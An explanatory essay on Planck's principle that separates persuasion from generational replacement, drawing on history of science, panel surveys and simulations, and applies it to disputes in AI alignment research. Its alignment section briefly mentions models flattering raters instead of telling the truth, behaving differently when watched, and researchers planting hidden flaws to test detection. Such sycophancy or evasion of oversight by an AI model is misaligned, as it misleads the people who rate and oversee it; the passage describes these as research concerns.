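# Planck's Principle and Generational Turnover among AI Alignment Researchers

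## What does Planck's principle claim, and why would it matter for AI alignment?

Planck's principle is the claim that a new scientific idea prevails because its opponents die and a new generation replaces them, not because anyone convinces those opponents. It is named after the German physicist Max Planck (1858–1947), who founded quantum theory in 1900. In *A Scientific Autobiography* (1949), written near the end of his life, Planck remarked that the opponents of a new truth eventually die and "a new generation grows up that is familiar with it". Most people know the remark from a later paraphrase, "science advances one funeral at a time".

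AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, is a young field, and almost none of its researchers have died. But it has grown fast, and many of its current researchers arrived after its first disputes began, often with different training from the founders. We can therefore still ask a version of Planck's question, which is whether a shift in the majority view comes from researchers changing their minds or from new people joining.

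### The dispute behind the remark

Planck disagreed with the common view among physicists of the 1880s that heat passing from a hot body to a cold one was like a weight sinking from a greater height to a smaller one. He had learned thermodynamics from the writings of Rudolf Clausius, the physicist who first clearly distinguished its two laws. The first law, the conservation of energy, applies to heat and weights alike. The second law concerns the direction of processes, which is where heat and weights differ. A sinking weight can lift another weight, and in the ideal case without friction everything can return to where it started, but nobody can completely undo the conduction of heat without leaving some other change. Planck called processes like heat conduction "natural", and physicists now call them irreversible. In his 1879 doctoral dissertation at Munich, he stated the second law using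 entropy, a quantity Clausius had introduced. His version says that the total entropy of the bodies involved increases in every natural process.

The dissertation had no effect. Planck recalled that none of his professors understood it. Of the two leading physicists in Berlin, Hermann von Helmholtz probably never read it, and Gustav Kirchhoff rejected it, arguing that entropy can be measured only through reversible processes and so must not be applied to irreversible ones. Clausius did not answer Planck's letters and was out when Planck tried to visit him in Bonn.

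Indifference later gave way to organised opposition. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Georg Helm led a school called Energetics, which made the analogy with the sinking weight into a basic principle. Its adherents held that the second law needed no assumption of irreversibility and disputed the existence of an absolute zero, arguing that only differences in temperature, as in height, could be measured. Planck believed he had a conclusive proof against them but made no headway with it. It was "simply impossible to be heard", he wrote, against the authority of men like Ostwald, Helm and the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach.

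Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory broke the deadlock. Boltzmann treated a gas as a large collection of molecules and found a quantity, H, that keeps decreasing as the gas approaches equilibrium. If entropy is defined as the negative of H, then entropy increases. Physicists then came to accept that heat conduction differs from a mechanical process. Planck conceded, with some bitterness, that his contribution had been "entirely superfluous". His famous sentence about dying opponents comes two pages later, as the lesson he drew from this experience.

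This is a strange lesson to draw, because by Planck's own account someone else's better argument settled the dispute, and he mentions no opponent whose death made a difference. The timing also fits the lesson badly. Planck gave few dates, but on one reckoning not much more than ten years passed between his first failed attempts and general acceptance. Counting from his dissertation makes the interval longer, since the fight with Energetics ran into the 1890s, but it is still short for a whole generation of physicists to die off.

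The two sides also weren't divided by age. Ostwald was only five years older than Planck, while Boltzmann, who won the argument for Planck's side, was fourteen years older than Planck. Boltzmann's opponents outlived him: he died in 1906, Mach in 1916, Helm in 1923 and Ostwald in 1932. Ostwald changed his mind and accepted atoms in print in 1909, in his mid-fifties, after experiments on Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a fluid. Kirchhoff's death did help Planck's career, though not his argument, because Planck took over his place in Berlin in 1889.

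### A conversion in Planck's own career

Planck himself came to accept a theory he had opposed. Through the 1890s he resisted Boltzmann's version of the second law, in which entropy is overwhelmingly likely but not certain to increase, because he wanted a law without exceptions. The historian of physics Martin Klein, in *Thermodynamics and Quanta in Planck's Work* (1966), traces how Planck gave up this requirement in several steps.

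In 1897 Planck began a series of five papers meant to derive irreversibility from electromagnetism without appealing to probability. He argued that a flat wave strikes a small oscillator and leaves it as an expanding spherical wave, which looks like a one-way process. Boltzmann pointed out that the equations also permit the reverse, in which a spherical wave closes in on the oscillator. Planck granted the point and added a statistical assumption of his own. In 1900 new infrared measurements contradicted the radiation law he thought he had derived from the second law of thermodynamics. He found a formula that fitted the data, and to explain it he adopted the method he had opposed, which was to count the ways a set of oscillators can share a given energy. He was 42, and he later called the step "an act of desperation".

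Other people in the same episode changed their minds faster. Planck presented his formula in Berlin on October 19, 1900. The experimenter Heinrich Rubens checked it against his own measurements that night and visited Planck the next morning to report that they agreed everywhere. Two other experimenters, Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim, at first thought they had found discrepancies, but they withdrew their objection when these turned out to come from a calculation error.

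Klein recounts that in 1910 Planck still rejected Albert Einstein's proposal that light itself consists of separate quanta, and advised physicists to change existing theory no more than they had to. He did not want to give up the successful wave theory of light for what he regarded as a few highly controversial arguments. Age can hardly explain all of why he changed his mind in 1900 but did not ten years later. In 1900 he faced measurements that his old view could not explain, and he did not think he faced any in 1910.

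Planck also put his principle in a milder form. *Quotations Max Planck*, a page in MacTutor, an online archive on the history of mathematics, quotes him as writing that an innovation rarely wins over its opponents gradually: "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul". Saul was the persecutor of Christians who became the apostle Paul. This milder form allows for converts such as Ostwald and Planck himself.

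### What Kuhn made of it

Planck's remark is probably famous largely because of Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. A paradigm, in his sense, is the theory, methods and model solutions that scientists in a field share and mostly take for granted. Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) argued that a new paradigm begins with one or a few people who have concentrated hard on the problems facing the old one, and who are usually "so young or so new" to the field that its habits bind them less than they bind their colleagues. Kuhn's "or" is important because age and time in the field can differ, as when a fifty-year-old arrives from another discipline and is as new as a student.

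In the same chapter, Kuhn quoted Planck and a similar remark by Charles Darwin, who looked to young naturalists rather than experienced ones for a fair hearing. But Kuhn rejected the usual conclusion that scientists are too human to admit a mistake. Rival paradigms differ over which problems matter and what counts as solving them, so in his view no proof can force a scientist to switch, and one who refuses need not be breaking any rule of science. He compared switching paradigms to a religious conversion.

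People who cite Kuhn in support of Planck's principle tend to leave out that he thought most scientists eventually accept a new paradigm, a few at a time and for a variety of reasons. He allowed that some, especially the older and more experienced ones, may resist for life. On this account, a field changes mostly through persuasion, and death removes the last holdouts.

Another part of the book helps explain how a generation becomes "familiar" with an idea. Kuhn argued that after a revolution, scientists rewrite the textbooks, and the new ones present the outcome as though the field had been heading there all along. Students who learn from them have little sense that there was ever a dispute. A whole cohort, meaning the people who entered a field in the same period, can therefore hold the new view without anyone having argued them out of the old one. Someone who compared the field before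 and after would see a large change of opinion, but might not find anyone who had changed their mind.

### Three claims in one slogan

People who quote Planck tend to conflate at least three claims. The age claim is that older scientists are slower than younger ones to accept new ideas. The gatekeeping claim is that eminent scientists hold a field back for as long as they are active in it. The succession claim is that fields change through replacement rather than persuasion. Replacement means that a field's balance of views shifts because of who enters and who leaves, while no individual changes their mind. Persuasion means that people who stay change their views.

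These claims are logically independent, and invented cases make that easy to see.

Suppose that scientists under forty take three years on average to accept a new theory and those over sixty take seven. The age claim is true of this field. But if everyone accepts the theory before long because of the evidence, and no senior scientist obstructs anyone, then the field has changed its view with little or no generational replacement.

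Or suppose that a field's leading figure is forty years old, edits its main journal and rejects every paper that uses a certain new method. Her colleagues, young and old, find the method interesting but cannot build careers on it. She leaves for a government post, and within two years the same colleagues have tried the method, seen that it works and adopted it. Her eminence held the field back, but age made no difference, and the people who changed their approach were already in the field.

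For the succession claim, consider a field of 100 researchers, 20 of whom hold some view. Nobody changes their mind. Over five years, 300 more people of similar ages join, 240 of whom already hold the view. Its share rises from 20 per cent to 65 per cent (260 out of 400), even though nobody dies or retires, older researchers are no more stubborn than younger ones, and nobody blocks anyone else's work.

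Planck's complaint about the authority of Ostwald, Helm and Mach concerns gatekeeping, and it may well have been fair. The sentence he drew from it states the succession claim, but his story offers almost no support for that claim. The ages of the people involved count against the age claim. Evidence for one claim therefore cannot be treated as evidence for another. Studies of how scientists of different ages received a new theory test the age claim, and a study of life-science fields that lost a leading researcher bears mainly on gatekeeping. Neither kind of study alone can establish that fields change by succession.

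### Alignment research and its disputes

Alignment researchers study how to build AI systems that do what people intend, and how to check that they do. For example, a system trained on human ratings of its answers may learn to give answers that please the raters rather than true ones, and if the subject is hard enough, the raters will not notice. Much of the field's concern is with systems more capable than their overseers, where such failures would be harder to catch and could do far more damage.

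The field's early community leaned towards theory. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion. The AI systems of those years were too weak to show most of the behaviour that worried these researchers, so they reasoned about idealised agents. They asked how an agent should choose when another agent can predict its choice, how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and whether one could design an agent that lets people switch it off even though this would prevent it from reaching its goal. Such research, on the mathematics of goal-directed agents and largely independent of present AI systems, is called agent foundations.

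People trained in machine learning began to arrive in larger numbers from the mid-2010s, many of them at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, from 2021, Anthropic. They mostly do empirical alignment research, which means running experiments on trained models, now mainly large language models. They may plant a hidden flaw in a model to see whether an inspection method finds it, or test whether a model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being watched. This work requires engineering skill and computing power, and its results fit the format of a machine-learning conference better than an essay on idealised agents does.

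The boundary between the two groups is blurry. Some of the theorists moved to experiments, some machine-learning researchers are as worried as anyone in the early community, and plenty of people in that community did no mathematics. Still, people from the two backgrounds tend to argue differently, and the sides in several disputes roughly match those backgrounds.

- How hard is alignment? Pessimists expect that a system far more capable than people will by default pursue ends that nobody chose, and that there may be no second attempt after a serious failure. Others expect that developers can find and fix problems step by step as systems improve, as in other kinds of engineering.

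- Do experiments on present models tell us much about much stronger ones? Sceptics answer that a method can work well on a model too weak to defeat it and then fail on one that is strong enough. Experimenters reply that present models already show early forms of the feared behaviour, and that theory without data has a poor record of its own.

- Is agent foundations needed at all? Its defenders think that nobody can reliably align a powerful agent without understanding what an agent is. Its critics doubt that the mathematics describes the systems that companies actually build.

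Most outsiders who have to act on these questions, such as funders, officials and students choosing a career, cannot judge the arguments themselves, so they look at what researchers in the field believe. Suppose they learn that the share of alignment researchers who expect present methods to suffice has risen from 20 to 65 per cent. If the original sceptics changed their minds because of new results, that is a good reason to worry less. But if the rise reflects who joined, as in the invented field of 100, it would not be evidence that anyone who knew the old arguments well had found them inadequate. The newcomers may still be right, and they may have weighed the evidence carefully before joining.

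Persuasion may also be harder in alignment than it was in the physics of 1900. Rubens could settle his doubts about Planck's formula in one night because he had the measurements and everybody agreed that they counted. Alignment researchers disagree about systems that nobody has built yet, and they also dispute whether today's experiments count as evidence about those systems. When evidence cannot settle a disagreement, the choice of who enters the field may matter more. This is a reason to take the succession claim seriously in alignment, but it does not show that the claim is true there.

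Planck's principle needs some adjustment before it applies to alignment. Planck was describing how a new truth spreads, and he wrote after his side had won. In alignment, nobody can yet say which side is right, and replacement could spread a mistaken view as easily as a correct one. The pace also differs, because deaths and retirements take decades to turn over a scientific field, while rapid entry can do it in a few years. If a field doubles in size every two years, its original members make up only a quarter of it after four years, even if they all stay.

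## How can replacement be told apart from persuasion?

In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, dropped the question. Some supporters had presumably changed their minds by then. Others had died, and younger adults who had never held the view had taken their place. The percentages alone don't show how much of the fall came from changed minds and how much from replacement. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses this case to introduce the problem, which also arises for research fields.

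### Change within people and change of people

The demographer Norman Ryder made the second source central to the study of social change. His essay *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (Ryder, 1985), first published in 1965, called the continual loss and renewal of a society's members "demographic metabolism". Each year's newborns grow up with different schooling, peers and historical experience from those born before them. The prevailing views in a society can therefore change over several decades even if hardly any adults change their minds.

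Researchers have to question the same people repeatedly to learn how often adults change. Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 items on attitudes and behaviour from General Social Survey panels conducted between 2006 and 2014. Each panel questioned the same adults three times over four years.

Two rounds of answers could not have shown whether people's views had changed lastingly, because people often give a different answer after misreading the question or being swayed by the news for a week. Kiley and Vaisey therefore used three rounds to compare two models. In the "settled dispositions" model, each person has a fixed baseline and departs from it only temporarily, so the first and second answers predict the third equally well. In the "active updating" model, changes last, so the second answer is the better predictor. They estimated the second answer's share of the predictive weight. A share of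 0.5 fits the settled dispositions model, and lasting change pushes it towards 1. For most items, the share was between 0.5 and 0.6.

Their example is a question about whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 switched between the first and second. If every switch had been temporary or a mistake, about half of these people, or 129, would have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change.

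Kiley and Vaisey estimate that, for most survey items, under 1 per cent of people durably changed their view over two years. About 40 per cent of the items showed no sign of lasting change. Trends that look alike in an opinion poll can have different causes. American opinion on gay marriage and on legalising marijuana both shifted considerably in those years. Many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage, whereas the shift on marijuana came mainly from cohort replacement.

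The method misses a shift in which everybody moves the same distance in the same direction, because the predictive weights don't change. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same items with a method that also tests for a shift in the average answer. They treated each panel separately, which gave 536 cases. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of these and the updating model in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. A simpler model, in which the average also stays fixed, fitted 83 per cent of cases acceptably.

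Other sociologists disagree about how far this generalises. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from much longer panels that attitudes change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes part of the dispute to researchers asking whether people change when they should have asked how much.

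These findings are at best a starting guess about scientists. Many of the survey items concern matters such as abortion and gender roles, on which people seem to have largely settled views by 18. But nobody that young has a settled view on whether experiments on a language model are good evidence about its successors, and researchers are supposed to revise their opinions when results come in.

### An identity for a growing field

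A research field can grow much faster than a national population, so any account of how opinion in the field changed has to include the numbers of people as well as their views.

A field compared at two dates has S stayers, who are present at both dates, X leavers, who are present only at the first, and E entrants, who are present only at the second. It has N₀ = S + X members at the first date and N₁ = S + E at the second. The share of the whole field that holds a given view is P₀ at the first date and P₁ at the second. The share among stayers is s₀ at the first date and s₁ at the second. The share among leavers at the first date is x, and the share among entrants at the second is e.

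The trick is to measure everything against s₀, the share of stayers who held the view at the start. At the second date the field differs from s₀ because stayers have moved and because entrants may think differently:

P₁ − s₀ = (S/N₁)(s₁ − s₀) + (E/N₁)(e − s₀)

At the first date it differs from s₀ only because the future leavers may think differently from the future stayers:

P₀ − s₀ = (X/N₀)(x − s₀)

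Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the field's share:

P₁ − P₀ = (S/N₁)(s₁ − s₀) + (E/N₁)(e − s₀) + (X/N₀)(s₀ − x)

The three parts on the right side of the equation are persuasion, entry and exit. Replacement is the sum of entry and exit. The derivation doesn't rely on assumptions about how scientists behave, so the equation holds for any field and any view.

In an invented example, a field has 300 researchers, half of whom hold some view. Over a few years, 60 of them leave and 360 others join. Half of those who leave hold the view, as do half of the 240 who stay. By the end of the period, the share among the stayers has fallen to 45 per cent, and 20 per cent of the entrants hold the view. The field now has 600 members, and 180 of them (108 stayers and 72 entrants), or 30 per cent, hold the view.

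| Part | Calculation | Change in share |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | (240/600) × (45% − 50%) | −2 points |
| Entry | (360/600) × (20% − 50%) | −18 points |
| Exit | (60/300) × (50% − 50%) | 0 points |
| Total | 30% − 50% | −20 points |

Entry accounts for nine-tenths of the fall. This doesn't require any deaths, since the 60 leavers may all have taken other jobs. Exit contributes nothing because the leavers held the same views as those who stayed, and this would be true even if twice as many had left.

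If 48 of the 60 leavers had instead held the view, only 102 of the 240 stayers (42.5 per cent) could have held it at the start. If no stayer changes and the entrants are as before, the share falls from 50 to 29 per cent, with 13.5 points of the fall due to entry and 7.5 to exit. This is closer to what Planck described, where the departure of opponents accounts for part of the change.

A large entry part does not show that established researchers are stubborn. If the stayers in the first example had dropped to 20 per cent, matching the entrants, persuasion would account for 12 points and entry for 18, because entrants make up 60 per cent of the field. In a field that grows this fast, entry will often outweigh persuasion whatever the older members do. To judge whether established researchers are open to argument, one should look at the stayers' own change, s₁ − s₀, before it is multiplied by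 their share of the field.

Even that figure measures only net change. A drop from 50 to 45 per cent among 240 stayers could mean that 12 people abandoned the view, or that 60 abandoned it while 48 others adopted it. The second case involves far more persuasion, but the identity gives two points for both.

The split also depends on the baseline. If no stayer had changed their mind, as the version above supposes, the share would have fallen to 32 per cent, so persuasion explains the last two points. If instead nobody had joined, the share would have been 45 per cent, so persuasion explains five points and entry the other 15. Both baselines are valid. Entry explains most of the fall either way, but where the two effects are closer in size, the choice of baseline could change which one appears larger.

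### What two surveys can hide

Using the identity requires knowing who stayed. Surveys of a research field usually cover whoever is willing to answer at the time, and they are often anonymous. Two such surveys give P₀ and P₁ but none of the other terms on the right-hand side.

That leaves a wide range of possibilities. With the invented headcounts, the share holding the view falls from 50 to 30 per cent, which leaves 180 people out of 600. If the stayers remained at 50 per cent and only 60 of the 360 entrants hold the view, the whole fall is due to entry. But the whole fall is due to persuasion if half the entrants hold the view and all 120 stayers who used to hold it have given it up.

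Asking respondents in the second survey when they joined the field helps a good deal, because it separates stayers from entrants. But it doesn't show what the stayers thought at the start, since the first survey also included people who have since left. In the example where 48 of the 60 leavers held the view, an analyst would see 50 per cent in the first survey and 42.5 per cent among the stayers in the second, and might well report that some stayers had been persuaded, even though none had changed their minds. The same error arises when dissenters remain in the field but stop answering surveys.

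The only way to avoid this is to ask the same people repeatedly, ideally three times. With two rounds, a count of converts would include many people whose new answers were mostly noise, like most of the 257 in the abortion example.

### Age, date and year of entry

It is also hard to tell why groups differ. Social scientists distinguish three influences on opinion: age effects, which come with growing older; period effects, which come from events that affect everyone at a certain date; and cohort effects, which are shared by people who were born, or who started something, at the same time. These effects are hard to separate because age is the date minus the year of birth, so any two of those quantities determine the third. For research fields, it is more useful to replace age with years in the field, which is the date minus the year of entry, but the same problem remains.

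Suppose that in 2020 a view is held by 40 per cent of those who entered a field in 2010 and 60 per cent of those who entered in 2020. In 2025 both figures are unchanged, and 70 per cent of that year's entrants hold the view. One explanation is that each year's entrants are two points more favourable than the last and nobody changes their mind after joining. Another is that the year of entry has no effect of its own, but experience in the field lowers support by two points a year while events raise everybody's support by two points a year, so the two effects cancel out for those already in the field. Both explanations fit these figures equally well, and would fit those of any later survey as long as the trends stayed linear.

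More data of the same kind can't separate the effects of age, period and cohort. Analysts have to add an assumption, such as that experience has no effect on the view in question. *Advances in age-period-cohort analysis* (Smith, 2008) describes any statistical separation of the three effects as depending on the choice of such "identifying restrictions."

Despite this problem, a common method for repeated surveys can roughly separate changes in members' views from changes in membership. It fits one slope for the survey date and another for the year of birth or entry, and the data are enough to determine both. The first slope measures how far existing members move over time, and the second measures how far successive cohorts differ. However, the slopes don't identify the causes. Members who move may be responding to evidence or just growing more cautious with experience, and only the first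 is persuasion in the ordinary sense. A gap between entrants and stayers may also be temporary. If newcomers are confident because they are new, they will lose that confidence in time, and the change they brought to the field will fade unless more newcomers keep arriving.

### Persuasion before entry

The identity counts an entrant's view as entry regardless of how the entrant came to hold it. In the first example, 72 of the 360 entrants held the view. A few years earlier, as students, 180 of the 360 may have held it, and 108 of those may have dropped it after reading both sides. All 18 points of the entry part would then come from people changing their minds in response to arguments before anyone counted them as members of the field.

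Kiley and Vaisey make a similar point about their own settled model, which implies only that any updating happened before the study began. For a national survey, that mostly means during childhood and adolescence. People join a research field as adults, often after years of following its debates, so any persuasion before they joined may have been recent and well informed. But they may not have been persuaded at all. Someone can pick up a view from an undergraduate supervisor, or from one of the rewritten textbooks that Kuhn described, without ever meeting the case against it. Or the field may have selected for the view by admitting mostly people who already agreed with those doing the admitting.

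Persuasion soon after entry causes the same problem. If a researcher joins a month after the first survey and changes her mind two years later, before the second, her new view counts as entry. Yearly surveys would have recorded her original view, so the change would count as persuasion. The longer the gap between surveys, the more persuasion in a growing field gets counted as entry. Surveying people when they join and about once a year afterwards would largely remove this distortion. To learn how their views changed before they joined, surveys have to ask what they used to think and why they changed their minds, and people's memories of their former opinions are not very reliable.

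### A simulation of retiring scientists

Persuasion and replacement can also depend on each other, as they do in one computer model of a scientific community. In *Social Effects in Science Modelling Agents for a Better Scientific Practice*, Martins (2009) placed 1,024 simulated scientists on a square grid, each with four neighbours. Each scientist favours one of two theories, A or B, with some degree of confidence. A is the better theory, but the simulated scientists don't have that information.

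At each step an agent sees which theory a neighbour favours, but not the neighbour's reasons or degree of confidence, and shifts its own confidence one notch towards that theory. An agent surrounded by supporters of B therefore becomes more and more certain of B, and would need an equally long run of contrary observations to change sides. A fixed fraction of the agents are experimenters. With probability ρ (Martins's notation), an experimenter observes nature instead of a neighbour, and that observation always favours A.

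In Martins's simulations, the community often fails to agree when agents don't retire. Martins started some runs with equal support for the two theories and made 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the agents experimenters. The wrong theory, B, disappeared only when 50 per cent were experimenters. With fewer, groups of non-experimenters kept confirming one another's opinion, so they went on supporting B however much the experimenters trusted their own results.

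Martins then let agents retire at random. A newcomer takes over the vacant place on the grid with only a weak opinion, and favours A with a probability equal to A's current share of the community. In these runs just 1 per cent of the agents supported A at the start. Retirement now helped the better theory to take over, provided that experimenters gave enough weight to nature. The threshold lay near ρ = 1/3. An experimenter with one neighbour on A's side and three on B's receives an average push towards A of

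ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − 3)/4 = (3ρ − 1)/2

which is positive only when ρ exceeds 1/3. Below that value theory A never spread, and in several runs its few supporters gave it up. Turnover without any experiments could also lead the community to a consensus when the retirement rate was high. Since nothing then favours the better theory, such a consensus could as easily settle on B.

Under the model's rules, replacing one agent with another leaves the balance of opinion unchanged on average, because agents retire at random, whichever theory they support, and newcomers take sides in proportion to the existing shares. Retirement helps A because it replaces agents who would need many contrary observations to change sides with agents who can change after one. The newcomers are then persuaded by experiments or by neighbours, so the result does not clearly support the succession claim. Yet an analyst who compared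 the community at two distant dates would find few agents present at both and would attribute nearly all of the change to the entry of newcomers.

A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is possible and under what conditions it works. Turnover might do nothing for a better theory, for example, when scientists give experiments too little weight, which most people would not have guessed from Planck's remark. The model can't show how much of the change in any real field is due to retirement, and Martins warns against using it for quantitative predictions. Its experiments never err, and its scientists publish nothing and give no arguments. Some results also depend on the grid. Martins (2018), in *Modelling Epistemic Systems*, replaced some of the links between neighbours with random links across the community. This made agreement on the better theory easier, although groups supporting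 the worse one survived where experiments carried too little weight.

The same chapter describes the retirement result as "confirming" Kuhn's idea that science accepts new paradigms because old scientists die. Kuhn expected most scientists to convert, but the claim would be too strong even if he hadn't. The agents grow stubborn with time because the updating rule makes them so, and only the record of how scientists received actual theories can show whether real scientists do too.

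## Are older scientists slower to accept new theories?

In *Planck's Principle* (1978), Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested whether older British scientists were slower to accept evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. They searched the scientists' writings for the date each one accepted that species evolve. According to Nintil, a blog that reviews research on how science works, 50 of the 67 scientists in the sample had accepted evolution by 1869. Their average age was 39.6, compared with 48.1 for the 17 who had not.

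This gap of eight and a half years fits the age claim, but age was a poor predictor of whether any one scientist would accept the theory. Ages varied widely within both groups, and age explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in acceptance. Charles Lyell, the leading British geologist of the time, accepted the theory in print at about 70. Among the 50 converts, age did not predict how soon they accepted it. Hektoen International, an online journal of medical humanities, reports a sample of 78 and no influence of age on acceptance. The claim about age is too strong, since the holdouts were clearly older on average.

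The result is much worse for the succession claim. Hull, Tessner and Diamond traced individual scientists' views over the decade, so they could observe persuasion directly, and three-quarters of the sample had accepted evolution by the end. However, they counted scientists as accepting evolution even if they doubted natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how it happens. Biologists argued about natural selection until the 1930s, and a study of that longer dispute might have given Planck's claim more support.

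Diamond then studied a dispute over cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history. The method divided economic historians from the late 1950s. Economists would expect older scholars to resist such a method even if they weren't stubborn, because learning it takes time and someone who will retire in five years has less to gain from the effort than someone with thirty-five years of work ahead. In *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, Diamond (1980) found that year of birth was statistically significantly related to acceptance, but again explained less than 10 per cent of the variance. In an unpublished paper from the same period, David Levy reported evidence against Planck's principle from another dispute among economists, over whether wage demands cause inflation.

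The historian of science Frank Sulloway studied a much larger set of cases in *Openness to Scientific Innovation*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Genius*. It covered 28 controversies between 1543 and the 1960s and almost four thousand scientists. According to Nintil's summary, scientists younger than the sample average were 1.6 times as likely to support an innovation as older ones, and supporters were on average 14.6 years younger than opponents. But the strength of the relation varied a great deal between controversies. For Freud's psychoanalysis, the correlation between age and acceptance was −0.50, so age explained about a quarter of the variance. For the nineteenth-century campaign against spontaneous generation, the idea that living things can arise from non-living matter, it was +0.09, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 43. With this much variation, the average is of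 little use for predicting the effect of age in the next dispute.

Nintil cites *Planck's Principle Revisited* (1995), by the economists Levin, Stephan and Walker, for the conclusion that age had little or no effect on the acceptance of cliometrics and plate tectonics. This summary omits the large effect of age early in the plate tectonics dispute, when older scientists were the first to accept the theory.

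### Plate tectonics and the cost of being early

From the mid-nineteenth century, most geologists assumed that continents stay where they are. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued in the 1910s that they drift, and geologists attacked him fiercely through the 1920s. British geophysicists revived the idea in the 1950s, when they reconstructed the Earth's ancient magnetic field from rocks. Harry Hess and a few other prominent scientists then took it up, but most of their colleagues still rejected it. In 1966 and 1967, new findings about the ocean floor, magnetism and earthquakes convinced many of the doubters that the crust consists of large moving plates.

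The sociologist Peter Messeri, in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), followed 96 North American earth scientists as their field came to accept that continents move. He used their publications to identify the year each began working on that assumption. He measured career age instead of age since birth and allowed for differences in eminence and research interests.

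Those who adopted the new view by 1963 were on average 19 career years older than those who had not. Those who adopted it in 1964 were 23 years older than the non-adopters. The gap started to narrow only in 1966, when opinion in the field began to turn. It then reversed, and later adopters were younger than those who still had not adopted the view. Few people adopted it before 1966, so the size of the early gap is uncertain. Even so, a gap of about twenty years is hard to reconcile with the claim that older scientists are slower to accept new theories.

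Messeri's explanation is that scientists' inclinations and the risks they can safely take both change over a career. Younger scientists have invested less in the old theory and may gain more from a new one, so they are more inclined to adopt it. But they depend more on the good opinion of referees, hiring committees and grant panels. A professor with a permanent post and a long list of publications can survive their disapproval.

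When most of a field thinks a theory is absurd, anyone who adopts it in print risks their reputation. Messeri calls this a high-risk context. Most young scientists who find the theory attractive lack the professional security to say so, which leaves a few mid-career and senior early adopters. Later, new evidence or a growing following makes the theory respectable, and adopting it becomes less risky. In this low-risk context, inclination matters more than security, so younger scientists convert faster. By the end, the remaining holdouts are mostly old, so looking only at this last stage makes Planck's principle seem correct.

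The acceptance of the oxygen theory in the eighteenth century followed a similar course. Chemists had explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, until Antoine Lavoisier argued that burning materials combine with oxygen from the air. For his book *Chemistry Transformed* (1978), the sociologist H. Gilman McCann examined papers written between 1760 and 1795 and found that younger authors were more likely to use Lavoisier's theory. But the first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Youth made a difference only after 1785, when chemists were converting in large numbers.

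The average age of scientists was falling in France in this period and rising in Britain, and McCann also argued that this ageing made British scientists of every age slower to accept Lavoisier's theory. This fits Messeri's account, because a young chemist surrounded by older sceptics has more to lose by disagreeing with them. But acceptance may also have been slower in Britain because its chemists were further from Lavoisier, and because Joseph Priestley, one of the most famous among them, defended phlogiston until his death in 1804.

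The early converts in France knew Lavoisier personally, and may have accepted his theory early because they had seen the experiments and could question him about them, whether or not their posts were secure. A proper test of Messeri's explanation would compare scientists of the same age and with similar contacts, some with permanent posts and some without.

Another difficulty is that Messeri dated acceptance by publication. If his explanation is right, some young geologists may have accepted moving continents well before 1966 and kept quiet. The early gap would then reflect differences in who could safely state the view, and perhaps very little difference in who held it. The same may be true of any field in which stating a view can harm a career, since a count of published opinions will miss junior people who hold it privately.

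Messeri's account may also explain why Hull, Tessner and Diamond found no relation between the age of Darwin's converts and how quickly they accepted his theory. If the early converts were mostly older and the later ones mostly younger, the two patterns could cancel out over the decade. But it is also possible that age made no difference, and a single figure for the whole decade is consistent with either explanation.

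The geological evidence is clearer on the succession claim. According to the physicist James Trefil, earth scientists gave up the fixed Earth in less than five years once the data arrived. If careers last forty years, about an eighth of a field's members will leave in five years. In a field of constant size where 10 per cent support the new theory at the start, support would reach only 22.5 per cent in that time, even if everyone who left was an opponent and every replacement was a supporter. If the field instead grew by half and all the extra entrants were also supporters, support would reach about 48 per cent. The great majority of earth scientists had accepted plate tectonics by the early 1970s, so many of them must have changed their minds.

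### An older convert and a younger holdout

Statistics on age do not show why individual scientists change their minds. Geoffrey Gorham's *Planck's Principle and Jeans's Conversion* (1991) examines the case of James Jeans, a British physicist who for years opposed the quantum theory that grew out of Planck's 1900 radiation formula before accepting it.

Jeans had helped derive the classical law for radiation from a hot body, which predicts far too much energy at short wavelengths. He tried to save classical physics by arguing that radiation and matter had not reached equilibrium, so the law did not yet apply to what experimenters were measuring. He was still defending this in 1911 at the Solvay conference in Brussels, where leading physicists met to discuss quanta.

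The French mathematician Henri Poincaré was also there. He was 57 and new to the subject, while Jeans was 34. Within a few months, Poincaré produced a mathematical argument that Planck's formula could hold only if energy changed in jumps. Jeans accepted it and announced his conversion at a meeting of the British Association in 1913.

The older man therefore accepted the new theory first, and his proof helped persuade Jeans. Jeans's conversion is nearly a counterexample to Kuhn's view that no proof can force a scientist to switch theories. It was possible because Jeans and his opponents agreed on the measurements that a theory of radiation had to explain. We can't infer from one case how common such conversions are, but this one shows that a prominent opponent can change his mind for reasons his colleagues can check.

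### Using new ideas in papers

In recent decades, researchers have turned to databases covering millions of papers. These are large enough to show small differences between age groups, but they record the words scientists use and the papers they cite, which are imperfect signs of what scientists believe.

In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2015) studied who took up new ideas in biomedical publications going back to 1946. They identified ideas by words and phrases in titles and abstracts. According to Nintil, researchers at the start of their careers took up new ideas at a rate of 22 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for those forty years in. Teams that combined a young researcher with an experienced one did so most often.

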